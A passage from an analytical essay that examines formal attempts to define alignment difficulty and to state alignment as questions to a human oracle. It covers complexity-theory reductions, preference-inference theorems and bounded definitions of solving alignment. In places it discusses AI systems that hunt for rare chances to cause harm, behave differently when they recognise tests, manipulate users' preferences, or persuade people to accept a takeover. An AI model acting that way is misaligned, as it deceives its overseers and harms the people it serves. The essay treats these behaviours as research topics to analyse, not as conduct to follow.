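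Yao anticipates this reply and argues that a capable, misaligned system will search for the rare cases in which it can do harm. If so, the failure rate on random inputs is the wrong measure, and the theorem about perfect safety is the relevant one. That theorem is also worst-case over policies, because it rules out a fast method that works for *every* policy. A developer has to check only one policy, and can design it to be easy to check. Yao allows for this by listing capability limits and systems that are safe by construction among the remaining options.

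Another of Yao's theorems is meant to extend impossibility results from perfect safety to any tolerance. In it, Yao claims that for every positive ε, policies with a failure rate of at most ε make up exactly zero percent of all parameter settings. This cannot be right, because every policy has a failure rate of at most 1. In Yao's own simulation of 50,000 random policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard rate below 0.01.

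A fast checker for every policy would also help us build one that passes, but only if we had the checker's code. We could then write the checker's run as a formula, as in Cook's proof, and search efficiently for a policy that passes, because such a checker would imply that P equals NP. If the checker consults a person, we have no code to write into the formula, so even a perfect checker might leave us with no better method than trying policies one at a time.

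Finally, co-NP has no special connection with alignment. Deciding whether a circuit never outputs 1 is also co-NP-complete. *The hard core of alignment is robustifying RL*, a LessWrong post, notes that problems may be complete for unclear reasons, so finding a complete one may not be illuminating. Yao's result is an example, since it shows a developer that checking is as hard as the tautology problem, but not how a solution to one alignment problem would help with another.

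### The argument from Rice's theorem

A more sweeping argument uses a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. Suppose a property depends only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written, and some programs have it and others don't. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. Never producing a harmful output is such a property, so no algorithm can decide it for every program.

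To see why, take any program P and input w, and write a program Q that runs P on w, discards the result and then produces a harmful output. Q does harm exactly when P stops on w. We could then use a perfect safety checker on Q to determine whether P stops, which Turing proved no algorithm can do in general.

Here an instance is any program, with unlimited time and memory. A language model that does a fixed amount of work per word and has a limit on the length of its replies always stops. If its inputs also have a maximum length, a checker could in principle try them all, and the difficulty becomes the one Yao describes. An AI agent that runs in a loop without a time limit is closer to Rice's assumptions, but its operator could ask whether it does harm within a trillion steps, which is decidable.

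Rice's theorem also leaves open whether people can prove particular programs safe. A program that refuses every request is easy to prove harmless. A builder needs only one useful program with such a proof, which the theorem does not rule out.

Here, as in co-NP, completeness depends on a problem's difficulty and not on its subject. If a program can recognise harmful outputs, then deciding whether a program ever produces one is equivalent, under many-one reductions, to deciding whether a program ever prints the digit 7. By that standard, the digit problem would also be alignment-complete.

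### Building agreement between people and AI

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) treats alignment as reaching agreement by exchanging messages. An instance contains M tasks and N agents, some of them human. Each task has a set of at most D possible states and a function f that gives each state a score between 0 and 1. Each agent starts with its own probabilities for the states and its own partial information. A solution is an exchange of messages after which any two agents' expected scores for each task differ by at most ε, with a total chance of failure below δ. For example, a doctor and an AI system might discuss how well a treatment would serve a patient until their estimates were within 0.05 of each other.

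The main theorem gives a protocol in which the number of messages is at most a fixed multiple of

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

With one task and two agents, this is a multiple of D + 1/(ε²δ²). If ε and δ are both 0.1, the second term is 10,000. But if 100 yes-or-no facts describe the patient's state, D is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, which is far too large to be practical.

Nayebi's lower bound implies that no protocol can avoid the communication overhead when there are exponentially many tasks or agents, even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. With limited computing power and noisy messages, Nayebi's protocols still succeed with high probability but take exponentially longer.

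A lower bound applies to every protocol, whereas the formula above only limits the communication that one protocol needs. Showing that a large D makes agreement impractical therefore requires a lower bound that grows with D, but in the paper's first version, from February 2025, the impractical dependence on D comes from the formula. Discussion of a follow-up, *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, refers to lower bounds that grow with D. As Nayebi recounts, Scott Aaronson had shown that agents who start with the same probabilities need only about 1/(δε²) messages, which is 1,000 in this example, however large D is. Nayebi drops that assumption because nobody can expect an AI system to start with the same beliefs as every person it works with.

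The success criterion is also limited because it requires the agents to agree, but not to be right. If a treatment deserves a score of 0.1 and both the doctor and the AI expect 0.9, they have succeeded. The criterion doesn't cover actions either, so an AI that agreed with the doctor about the scores and then ignored them would pass. Nayebi assumes cooperative agents, which makes the lower bounds more convincing, because a deceptive AI is unlikely to make agreement easier. However, this assumption also means that the protocols guarantee little about an AI that has reasons to mislead.

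Nayebi presents earlier proposals, including debate, as special cases with ε and δ equal to 0. With δ equal to 0, the criterion as printed requires the probability of agreement to exceed 1, though changing "greater than" to "at least" fixes this. The treatment of debate is more doubtful, because Nayebi requires the two debaters to agree. The debate theorems require only that the judge reach the right verdict, and a dishonest debater can dispute that verdict to the end.

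These bounds measure the resources needed to solve one family of problems and do not reduce one alignment problem to another. They could still help a theory of alignment-completeness, because Samin's pessimistic conclusion lacks a lower bound on the resources full alignment requires.

### Is specifying human limits AI-hard?

Yampolskiy's theory of AI-completeness contains reductions, and one safety argument uses the theory directly. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) propose limiting an AI system to roughly human ability so that people can keep control of it. They claim that specifying the limits of human cognition comprehensively is AI-hard. They argue that a full specification would have to determine which questions people can answer in a given time and which answers they are likely to give. Anyone who had it could pass the Turing test,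 so the Turing test reduces to writing the specification. Since they take the Turing test to be AI-complete, the specification is AI-hard.

Whether the reduction holds depends on what the specification contains. Suppose first that it lists only facts about human abilities, for example that most adults can hold about seven items in mind and that few can multiply two five-digit numbers in their head within a minute. This would help a machine avoid answers that look inhumanly good, but would not help it answer "What did you think of the last film you saw?" The machine would need another source for its ability to converse, so the reduction fails.

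If the specification instead lets a machine ask whether a person would be likely to give a particular reply, the machine can recognise a good answer but still has to find it. At five bits per character, there are 2⁵⁰⁰ possible replies of 100 characters, far too many to try. The reduction works if the machine can also ask whether some likely reply *begins* with certain letters. It can then build the reply letter by letter in about 500 questions, as it can with a human oracle that answers only yes or no. The reduction also works if the specification produces typical human replies on request, but such a specification is already a program that imitates people, and the reduction only copies its output.

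So the claim holds only for specifications that already nearly solve the Turing test. Even then, it shows only that the task is at least as hard as seeming human to a judge. Concluding that the task is AI-hard also requires Yampolskiy's theorem that the Turing test is AI-complete, and that theorem fails for questions that only experts can answer.

The result also has little bearing on the safety proposal. Trazzi and Yampolskiy recommend particular caps rather than trying to write a comprehensive specification. For example, they recommend at most 10 gigabytes of storage, because a system with more could store all of English Wikipedia. The hardness of the complete task doesn't make it hard to set a cap, and it doesn't show that the caps would keep a system safe.

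### A candidate definition

A better definition could start from search problems, in which the solver has to produce an object and not just answer yes or no. A building problem consists of a set of instances and a relation R. An instance i describes what people want and what they have to work with, and R(i, s) holds if the system s meets that description. A solver takes any instance i and returns a system s for which R(i, s) holds.

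We say that a building problem B **reduces to** A within the budget (h, t, p) if some procedure turns every solver for A into a solver for B that succeeds with probability at least p on each instance, using at most h hours of human work and t steps of computing. The procedure may call the solver for A and run the systems that solver returns, whose steps count towards t. A is **alignment-complete** for a class C within that budget if A belongs to C and every problem in C reduces to A.

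The budget uses hours of human work because a single question to a person can contain the whole problem, so the number of questions doesn't measure how much work the person does. It uses definite numbers because lookup tables make any definition that refers only to rates of growth trivial. The budget could also be measured by the extra work required compared with a project that ignores safety. Arbital's *Difficulty of AI alignment* grades difficulty partly in this way, noting that making an operating system more secure adds rather more than 5% to its development time.

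The procedure must work with *every* solver for A. If A is specified only as "answers research questions and accepts correction", the procedure must therefore succeed even with an assistant whose research is poor. Adding requirements to A makes the reduction easier but makes a solver for A harder to build.

The probability p is harder to improve than in ordinary computing, where we can rerun an algorithm that finds a correct answer half the time until an answer passes a check. A builder can do this only if someone can recognise a system that meets the specification, which is the checking problem. Without a reliable check, failures accumulate along a chain of reductions. Three reductions that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed about 73% of the time, if their failures are independent.

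The class C also depends on what people mean by the alignment problem. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* defines a solution without requiring safety in still more powerful systems, safety while competing with reckless developers, permanent safety or AI systems with perfect motives. Requiring any of these would add harder problems to C, and a problem that was complete for the original class might not be complete for the larger one.

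### From a research assistant to full alignment

Let B be full value alignment, meaning a system that acts on all the values of the people it serves. Let A be a minimal target, an assistant that does bounded research tasks as well as an experienced researcher and lets its operators stop or modify it. The natural reduction from B to A has six steps.

| Step | Premise it needs | Is the premise proved? |
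|---|---|---|
| Call the solver for A to get an assistant | None, since a reduction assumes a solver | Not needed |
| Divide B into research tasks | Bounded tasks of the kind A covers add up to all of B | No |
| Have the assistant do the tasks | Every assistant that meets A's specification does these particular tasks well | No, but there is evidence for tasks with measurable results |
| Have people check the results | Checking takes at most h hours and exposes serious errors, including deliberate ones | No, but debate theorems cover an idealised judge |
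| Build a system from the results | Correct research is enough to produce the system within t steps | No |
| Conclude that the system meets B | R settles what counts as full value alignment | No |

The evidence for the third step comes from experiments in which AI agents did alignment research. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its automated researchers significantly reduced ten known alignment failures. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark they had not been developed on and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, but the researchers had at most eight hours each. Anthropic limits its conclusion to "well-characterized failures", for which benchmarks can measure success. Full value alignment also includes tasks with no benchmark, such as deciding what to measure.

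Checking matters even if the assistant is good. Suppose the division produces 200 tasks, every result has to be right, and each result has a 0.99 probability of being right after checking, independently of the others. The chance that all are right is about 13%. If the probability for each result is 0.999, that chance rises to about 82%. An argument that could tolerate some errors would do better, and the stability conditions in the debate theorems measure this tolerance. Nobody has shown that a solution to alignment could be an argument of this kind.

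If the assistant is willing to accept correction, people can repair or replace it once they notice a mistake, but this willingness doesn't help them find a plausible error in its work. Correctability therefore cannot substitute for the checking premise in this reduction.

There is also pressure to expand the minimal target. In the discussion of Nayebi's follow-up work, one contributor advised encoding corrigibility, meaning acceptance of human correction, rather than all human values, and letting that provable core keep the system safe while it works. Another replied that the core should also include not killing all humans. Each such addition removes a danger but moves A closer to B. If A eventually includes everything in B, the reduction becomes trivial and the plan loses its easy first step.

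"Safe automated research is alignment-complete" combines at least five claims, and someone could reject one and accept the rest. This does not show that the reduction fails. Leike's argument that people can follow the assistant's work addresses the checking premise, while Samin's argument mostly concerns how hard A is to build.

### When almost everything is complete

A definition of this kind can be too generous. Under polynomial-time many-one reductions, every problem in P with at least one yes instance and one no instance is P-complete, including deciding whether a number is even, because the reduction can solve the given instance itself. Exponential-time reductions would similarly make nearly every problem in NP NP-complete.

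Complexity theorists avoid this by limiting the reduction's memory. A logarithmic-space reduction can store little more than a few positions in its input, which is not known to be enough to solve every problem in P. Under these reductions, evaluating a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates on given inputs is P-complete, but no one has shown that deciding whether a number is even is P-complete.

The budget (h, t, p) has the same weakness. If h hours of human work are enough to solve every problem in C directly, the procedure can ignore the solver for A, and building a safe thermostat would be alignment-complete. To exclude this, h must be less than the number of hours needed to solve at least some problems in C directly, but nobody knows how many hours full alignment would take. A million might be far too few, or enough to make the definition trivial.

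We can at least test any proposed reduction by replacing A with something trivial. If the procedure would still work with a thermostat in place of the research assistant, the people carrying it out are doing all the work. The six-step reduction passes this test because a thermostat cannot do the research tasks. But if the human checkers had to redo most of the research to find the assistant's errors, the assistant would contribute little more than the thermostat.

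### When nothing is complete

A class can also lack a complete problem. NP has one that is easy to define. Given a checking program, an instance and a time limit, the problem is to decide whether any proof makes the program accept the instance within the limit. Every problem in NP reduces to this one by using its own checking program as the input program. This works because any program with a time limit is a legitimate NP checker.

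BPP is different because it admits only programs that are right with probability at least two-thirds on every input, and no algorithm can tell which programs meet that condition. A universal problem like the one for NP would have to include programs that accept some inputs exactly half the time, and nobody knows an efficient way to handle them. In 1982, Sipser constructed an oracle relative to which BPP has no complete problem, so no argument that relativises can prove that one exists. Whether BPP has a complete problem without the oracle is an open question. If BPP equals P, as many theorists expect, it has complete problems, but nearly every problem in it is complete under polynomial-time reductions.

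Alignment problems resemble BPP in this respect. A specification is useful only if some system can meet it in every situation, and we can't tell from its text whether one can. Complexity theorists often handle such cases with a promise, which lets a solver return anything when the condition fails. With a promise, we can easily state a complete building problem: given any specification that some system can meet, build such a system. Every building problem in the class reduces to it in one call. But this is just the general alignment problem, so the commenter's charge of tautology is fair. Researchers want a narrow problem that is complete for a reason that isn't obvious, as clique is for NP.

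C may also lack a complete problem if it is open-ended. *alignment is infinite* distinguishes a "big" alignment problem, making things go well while thinking keeps improving forever, from "small" ones, such as creating one system smarter than humanity that is fine to create. If C covers the big problem, it contains a separate building problem for every level of capability. If the resources needed to solve these problems grow without limit, no single A with a fixed resource limit can be complete, unless a solution at one level also helps with all the higher ones. The class of all decidable problems lacks a complete problem under polynomial-time reductions for a similar reason.

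Bootstrapping, in which each system helps to build the next, is an attempt to get around this with a chain of reductions, one for each level. Even if each step independently succeeds with probability 0.99, a chain of 100 steps succeeds only about 37% of the time, and an endless chain almost certainly fails unless its steps become more reliable along the way. A small alignment problem needs only a finite chain, so a complete problem could exist for a class of small problems even if none exists for the big one, provided that its specification determines which systems are acceptable to create.

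## Can alignment be put as questions to a human oracle at all?

The candidate definition of a building problem uses a relation R to say whether a finished system does what people want, but it leaves open where R comes from. The obvious source is people's own answers. Suppose a system s produces the output s(x) in situation x, and an oracle O says whether people would accept a given output in a given situation. We could then say that s is aligned if

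O(x, s(x)) = yes for every situation x.

In the naive version of this definition, O gives whatever answer people would give if asked today. HCH and the stochastic oracle of the debate theorems also use people's judgement as the standard of correctness. Several critics argue that alignment cannot be written in this form. Some of their arguments work only against the naive version, while others would hold for any choice of O.

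### Questions without a settled answer

An oracle must have one fixed answer to every question. A Future of Life Institute podcast introducing the work of AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes human values as changeable, manipulable, under-defined and contradictory. If values are under-defined, some questions have no answer, and if they are contradictory, some have more than one. For example, few people have a settled view on whether a company may keep running a digital copy of an employee who has died.

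Even familiar questions can lack a fixed answer. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites experiments in which trivial circumstances changed people's answers. The order of the questions affected how people assessed their own values, and the last digits of their social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An oracle's answer depends only on the question on its tape, so a person swayed by the previous question is not an oracle. We could fix this by writing the circumstances on the tape too, as the machine that takes the Turing test does with its transcript. Every string then has a fixed answer, but the same question appears in many strings with different answers, and O does not determine which answer counts.

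People also disagree with one another. *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake*, an essay on an online forum, finds fault with each candidate for whose answers an AI system should follow: individual users, shareholders, democratic majorities, the developers, or an objective morality. Following users can enable malicious ones, for instance, and positive feedback from users had recently made OpenAI's GPT-4o so flattering that the company withdrew the update. A commenter replied that most societies already have a workable rule, under which capable adults decide about their own welfare but may not significantly harm others. This rule settles whose answer counts for many decisions, such as what to eat tonight. But it relies on people already agreeing about what counts as harm, and it does not help when the person deciding has no settled preference.

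### Defining what people would want

The usual reply is to replace actual people with idealised ones. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI system should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Roughly, this is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. The proposal covers questions that nobody has considered yet, but a program couldn't use it as a definition because it includes no method for working out what someone would want if they knew more.

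Specifying an AI system's values by reference to such an ideal, instead of listing them, is called *indirect normativity*, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Paul Christiano, who later helped to propose AI safety via debate, expressed the idea mathematically in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He claimed that, to his knowledge, his was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a system pursued it without restrictions, though he did not claim to have solved the problem of controlling AI.

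*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a critical essay, summarises the construction. It starts with a mathematical model b of a single human brain. Next comes a specification of an environment e, in which the modelled brain spends centuries reflecting on the nature of the good. At the end, the brain produces a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. If run(e, b) stands for the result of simulating the brain in that environment, the definition is

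U = run(e, b),

and the AI system's goal is to make U as large as possible.

The construction replaces "what we would want" with the output of a program. Once somebody has written down b and e, that output is mathematically well defined, even if nobody runs the program. The essay compares it to the number of primes below 2 raised to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to define but hard to compute. The hope is that a capable AI system could estimate U well enough to act on it, although people cannot.

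The comparison makes the proposal look better than it is. Nobody can count those primes, but a theorem implies that about one number in 9 × 10²⁹ below the limit is prime, and the resulting estimate of the total is off by only about one part in 10³⁰. No theorem bounds the likely error in an estimate of what someone would conclude after centuries of thought. Running the simulation might be easier than estimating its result. If simulating one second of thought takes 10¹⁷ steps, simulating a century takes about 3 × 10²⁶, and a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would finish in ten years.

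The construction mainly lacks b, the brain model, and e, the environment. Nobody can yet write down a model of a particular person's brain, and the definition doesn't say whose brain to use. The environment has to keep the simulated person sane and honest for centuries and supply whatever they need to think well, such as books, company or other experts. Each of these choices could change U. The person also has to reflect until further reflection would not change the result, but nobody has shown that a person's views would ever settle, or that two people who started with different views would reach the same U.

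The result also has to guide action. *Indirect decision theory*, an entry on the website Arbital, defines the utility U of a possible world as how good its author would judge that world to be after an idealised process of reflection. The AI system should then choose the action a that gives the highest expected value of U, given that it does a. The entry notes that the meaning of "given that it does a" is unspecified, which matters if, for example, other people predict the system's choice and respond before it acts. The entry proposes leaving the meaning of this phrase to the AI system as well.

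*Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* objects that if we rely on an AI system to work out our idealised values, we cannot check its answer and would have to assume that the system was already aligned. This is a serious practical difficulty, because there seems to be no short proof that an estimate of U is right. But U would still give an answer to every question, even if we could not check our estimate of it. Unsettled values are therefore a problem only for the naive oracle. An idealised oracle has fixed answers by construction, and the remaining dispute is whether we should want a system to follow them.

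### When the machine can change the answers

People's answers can change because of what the machine does, whereas an oracle for satisfiability gives the same answers regardless. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) treats this problem formally. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a machine that acts over a series of steps. The process has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule T for how likely each action is to lead to each next state, and a reward function R that scores every step.

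Their version, a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, replaces the single reward function with a family of them, one R_θ for each "cognitive state" θ in a set Θ. A cognitive state includes a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. The rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the total reward under R_θ. Carroll and colleagues call a process "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach.

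In their simplest example, an AI system chooses at each step whether to show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and not showing them returns him to his natural state. He scores each showing at −100 in his natural state and +100 as a conspiracy theorist. Suppose doing nothing scores 0, Bob starts in his natural state, and there are ten steps.

| Who scores the steps | Always show | Never show | Best policy |
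|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | 800 | 0 | Show |
| Bob as he is at the end | 1,000 | 0 | Show |
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 | 0 | Never show |
| Both versions, each with a veto | 1,000 and −1,000 | 0 | Never show |

The first row starts with a loss of 100 and then gains 100 on each of the next nine steps. According to Carroll and colleagues, a recommender system that learns from clicks over time is close to this case, because each click reflects the user's state at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers is closer to the second row, and can encourage the chatbot to win good ratings by flattery or hiding information.

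Letting Bob's original self decide seems to avoid the problem only because of where he started. If he had begun as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy by that standard would be to keep him one, and to push him back if he lost interest. The standard can also harm people, judged by their later preferences. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life if he had it. A system that serves the original ambition encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him at it, even though he loses 10 points a step by his new preferences.

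The veto in the last row avoids both kinds of harm, but it often permits only inaction. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such standards, including planning only one step ahead, and find that each either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Planning further ahead strengthens the incentive for some kinds of influence. Suppose that changing a user subtracts 10,000 points once and adds one point at every later step. A system that scores each step by the user's state at that step will make the change if it plans more than about 10,000 steps ahead, or 500 days at 20 steps a day. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. But a system that plans only one step ahead may favour clickbait, since it ignores the loss of trust that follows.

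The numbers alone do not determine whether the influence is wrong. The same −100 and +100 could describe a child who hates piano lessons and comes to love them, and most people would judge that case differently. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure of the problem may not be enough to identify the right standard.

If the person's state θ is part of the question, the oracle has a fixed answer O(x, θ) for each pair. Carroll and colleagues argue that this leaves the standard just as unsettled, because someone still has to decide which θ to use. The natural choice, the person's state at each step, gives the first row of the table, in which the system converts Bob.

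Another repair is to choose one privileged state in advance and always use its answers. Carroll and colleagues list Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition as an example, and Christiano's simulated brain works the same way, because nothing the AI system does to people can alter a fixed program. This makes the oracle immune to influence, but the system can still influence the actual people who live with the results, as it did with the poet. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that anyone could obtain an idealised person's answers. They mention that the philosopher Roderick Firth, who argued in 1952 that an ideal observer should settle ethical questions, required the observer to be omniscient.

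An oracle cannot choose its own θ. If we ask Bob whose answers to use, the natural Bob and the conspiracy-theorist Bob will each name himself. The argument from influence therefore defeats the naive oracle and any other formulation in which asking people is supposed to settle everything, because somebody has to decide, without the oracle's help, which version of a person to ask. Parents, teachers and therapists face the same decision, and Carroll and colleagues take some comfort from the fact that people usually help one another acceptably without a theory of how to make it.

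### Behaviour that fits opposite values

A machine could also try to infer people's values from what they do and say. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair (p, R). The reward function R represents what the person wants. The planner p turns those wants into behaviour, and it includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A policy π specifies what the person does in every situation, and the pair is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

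Suppose Lena takes an umbrella whenever it rains. Here are two compatible pairs:

- Lena wants to stay dry, and she picks the action that serves her wants best.
- Lena wants to get wet, and she picks the action that serves her wants worst.

Both explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching Lena for longer cannot separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The proof uses the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. So everything a person does is consistent with any set of wants.

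Armstrong and Mindermann show that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well, does not help here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. A pair can't be much simpler than the behaviour, since applying the planner to the reward function reproduces the behaviour. But three absurd pairs are almost as simple as the behaviour, because each needs only a few instructions beyond a description of it. In the first, the person wants nothing and acts as they do regardless. In the second, they want only to take, at each moment, the action they do take, and they choose it for that reason. The third reverses both the wants and the planner of the second.

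A realistic account of a person needs many more, because it must record the size and form of their biases, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this makes the realistic pair more complex than the absurd ones. They do show that reversing both parts of any pair barely changes its complexity, so we cannot use simplicity to determine whether Lena wants to be wet or dry. Both claims assume a reasonable programming language, because one designed for the purpose could give any chosen pair a very short description.

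A machine that made no assumptions would also have no safe way to hedge. Regret is how much worse a policy does than the best policy, judged by what the person actually wants. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result which implies that, whatever the machine does, some reward function gives it at least half the largest possible regret. Suppose it must press one of two buttons, without knowing which is worth +1 to the person and which is worth −1. If it always presses the same button, it may do 2 points worse than the right choice. If it flips a coin, it does 1 point worse on average, and no other policy guarantees a smaller average loss.

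The theorem also covers an oracle's answers. If we treat questions as situations and answers as actions, π is the table of what Lena would say to every possible question. Her saying that she wants to stay dry still fits the second pair, provided she also reports her wants in reverse. So even a machine with unlimited access to her answers could not deduce her values from them alone.

One response is to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A modest one, that people usually choose what they want over its opposite, rules out the second account of Lena. People must already share many such assumptions, because they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. But modest assumptions leave many cases unresolved. If someone says they won't eat a doughnut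 and then eats it, a machine needs a more detailed theory of human weakness to decide whether they wanted it.

Another possible solution is to examine how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and believe from the cards that she will. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and believe from his confident play that he has the better hand. These wants are opposite, but either one, with its matching belief, explains the call. If we could read Alice's decision procedure, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half, or that it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is *below* one half. The two procedures suggest different wants, provided that we interpret their parts correctly, which is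 a hard problem when the procedure is in a human brain. An oracle is a black box, so we cannot examine its decision procedure.

We could also define people's answers as correct, rather than treat them as evidence of deeper values. The theorem would then not apply, but we would have to give up the idea that people can be wrong about what they want. The argument from behaviour therefore applies to any oracle, idealised or not, unless its answers are right by definition. Economists who infer preferences from purchases face the same problem and usually handle it by assuming that buyers are rational.

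Uncertainty about a person's values can also give a machine a reason to change them. Suppose a machine can leave a person alone and score 10 by their present wants, or manipulate them into wanting something easy to supply. Manipulation scores 20 if the new wants count as genuine and 9.95 if they don't. A machine that gives the new wants only a 1% chance of being genuine expects 0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 9.95, or about 10.05, from manipulation, so it prefers to manipulate. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that similar incentives arise whenever a person is not fully rational, because a machine can gain by overriding their mistakes.

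### Cases nobody has asked about

In 1982, the philosopher Saul Kripke defined an operation called "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If someone has only ever calculated with numbers below 57, nothing they have done shows whether they were adding or "quadding". In the same way, two AI systems can give identical answers to every question people have asked and still behave differently in a situation nobody has asked about.

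If a hospital's drug orders each have 30 yes-or-no details, there are more than a billion possible orders. A million queries to human experts would leave about 99.9% of them unchecked, and two systems that agree on the million could disagree on all the rest. Choosing the queries at random would probably expose any large difference, but only among orders drawn in the same way as the sample. Similarly, a program that learned to recognise cats from indoor photographs may fail on pictures taken by a drone.

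A system may also behave differently because it recognises the test. In 2015 American authorities revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI system with aims of its own might also change its behaviour during tests, without anyone having programmed it to.

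We can still state the problem as an oracle problem. The condition O(x, s(x)) = yes covers every situation x, and O has an answer for each one, whether or not anyone has asked. But people cannot establish that the condition holds by asking a limited number of questions. Ordinary engineering has the same limitation, since nobody tests a bridge under every combination of traffic, wind and temperature. Engineers use a theory of materials to predict the untested cases. Nobody has a comparably reliable theory of how a large neural network will behave in new situations, so the limitation is more dangerous for AI systems.

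One reply is that the system, once in use, could consult a person before acting in each new case. At one minute per order, a hospital with 5,000 orders a day would need about 83 hours of human attention daily. The debate theorems are meant to reduce this time, and the hospital could also ask only about unusual orders, if it could reliably identify them. Consulting people also works only while they have settled answers to the new questions.

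### Does alignment have a final solution?

Kaarel Hänni argues in *alignment is infinite* that no protocol fixed in advance could keep things going well while thinking improves forever. Each new way of thinking needs its own attention, and people can seldom understand it properly before it is in use or close to it. Hänni doubts that a bright person in 1900 could have foreseen the internet and learned how to manage it. Likewise, mathematicians could hardly have understood the axiomatic method before anyone used it, and Gödel discovered some of the most important facts about it only some two thousand years after Euclid.

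Hänni considers the reply that a finite "Grand Method" could handle this endless variety, and answers that it would amount to a fixed protocol for doing all of mathematics and science. Such a protocol exists for mathematics in one sense, because a short program can list every theorem that follows from given axioms. But the program doesn't settle which axioms to adopt or which theorems are worth having, and Gödel showed that no program of this kind lists all the truths of arithmetic. Hänni's claim is about this kind of open-ended judgement, and Hänni argues for it by example and analogy, without a proof.

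*Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* reaches a similar conclusion from everyday cases. People manage marriage, parenting and international relations continually, rather than solving them once in a paper, because everyone involved keeps changing. The essay argues that the same will be true of AI systems and the people who live with them, and that it will be harder because the AI systems may be the more powerful party. It still supports alignment research, but proposes measuring its success by how well people go on adapting.

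An endless task can still have an exact specification. An air-traffic control system never computes a final answer, but engineers can require that it never let two aircraft come too close, and computer scientists have had formal languages for such requirements since the 1970s. An oracle machine could likewise keep consulting people for as long as it runs. Alignment needs continual maintenance, as operating system security does, but that alone doesn't rule out an oracle formulation.

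Hänni's argument goes further, because it implies that the standard of success must develop too. Christiano's simulated person eventually stops reflecting, and U is fixed from then on. If no stage of reflection is advanced enough to judge all later ways of thinking, then U will eventually be out of date, and so will any other fixed oracle. So if Hänni is right that understanding never becomes complete enough, no formulation with a fixed oracle works for the whole future. The argument doesn't affect Hänni's "small" alignment problems, because each of them is finite.

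Carlsmith's definition of solving the alignment problem concerns a limited problem of this sort. People have solved it if they have avoided a bad takeover by AI systems, built superintelligent AI agents, gained access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and become able to get a significant part of those benefits from the agents themselves. People who never build such agents have avoided the problem, not solved it. The definition doesn't require the agents to share anyone's values, so people could meet it by keeping the agents under control and getting useful work from them.

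This is a much lower standard than making a system act on everyone's idealised values and then giving it irrevocable control. Carlsmith thinks the higher standard is unnecessarily ambitious, and notes that people do not usually think a good future requires such exact control over it. He also accepts part of the case for continuing work, because whether an agent tries to seize power depends on its options as well as its motives, so the requirements on its motives change as the world changes.

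Carlsmith's definition would also be easier for a human oracle to apply. He describes a bad takeover as one flagrantly contrary to the intentions and interests of the people who design or use the systems. People who disagree about how to comfort a friend, or who have never thought about digital copies of the dead, could still agree that a system had seized control of a government against everyone's wishes. A few coarse questions with clear answers would cover much of the definition, although people would still have to judge what the main benefits are.

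A persuasive system might still bring people to welcome its rule, and whether the takeover counted as bad would then depend on whether we asked them before or after it. We could fix the date of the question in advance, at the risk of locking people into their present views. For a question as coarse as who governs, that risk may be worth taking, because people can revise a wrong early answer as long as they still hold power.
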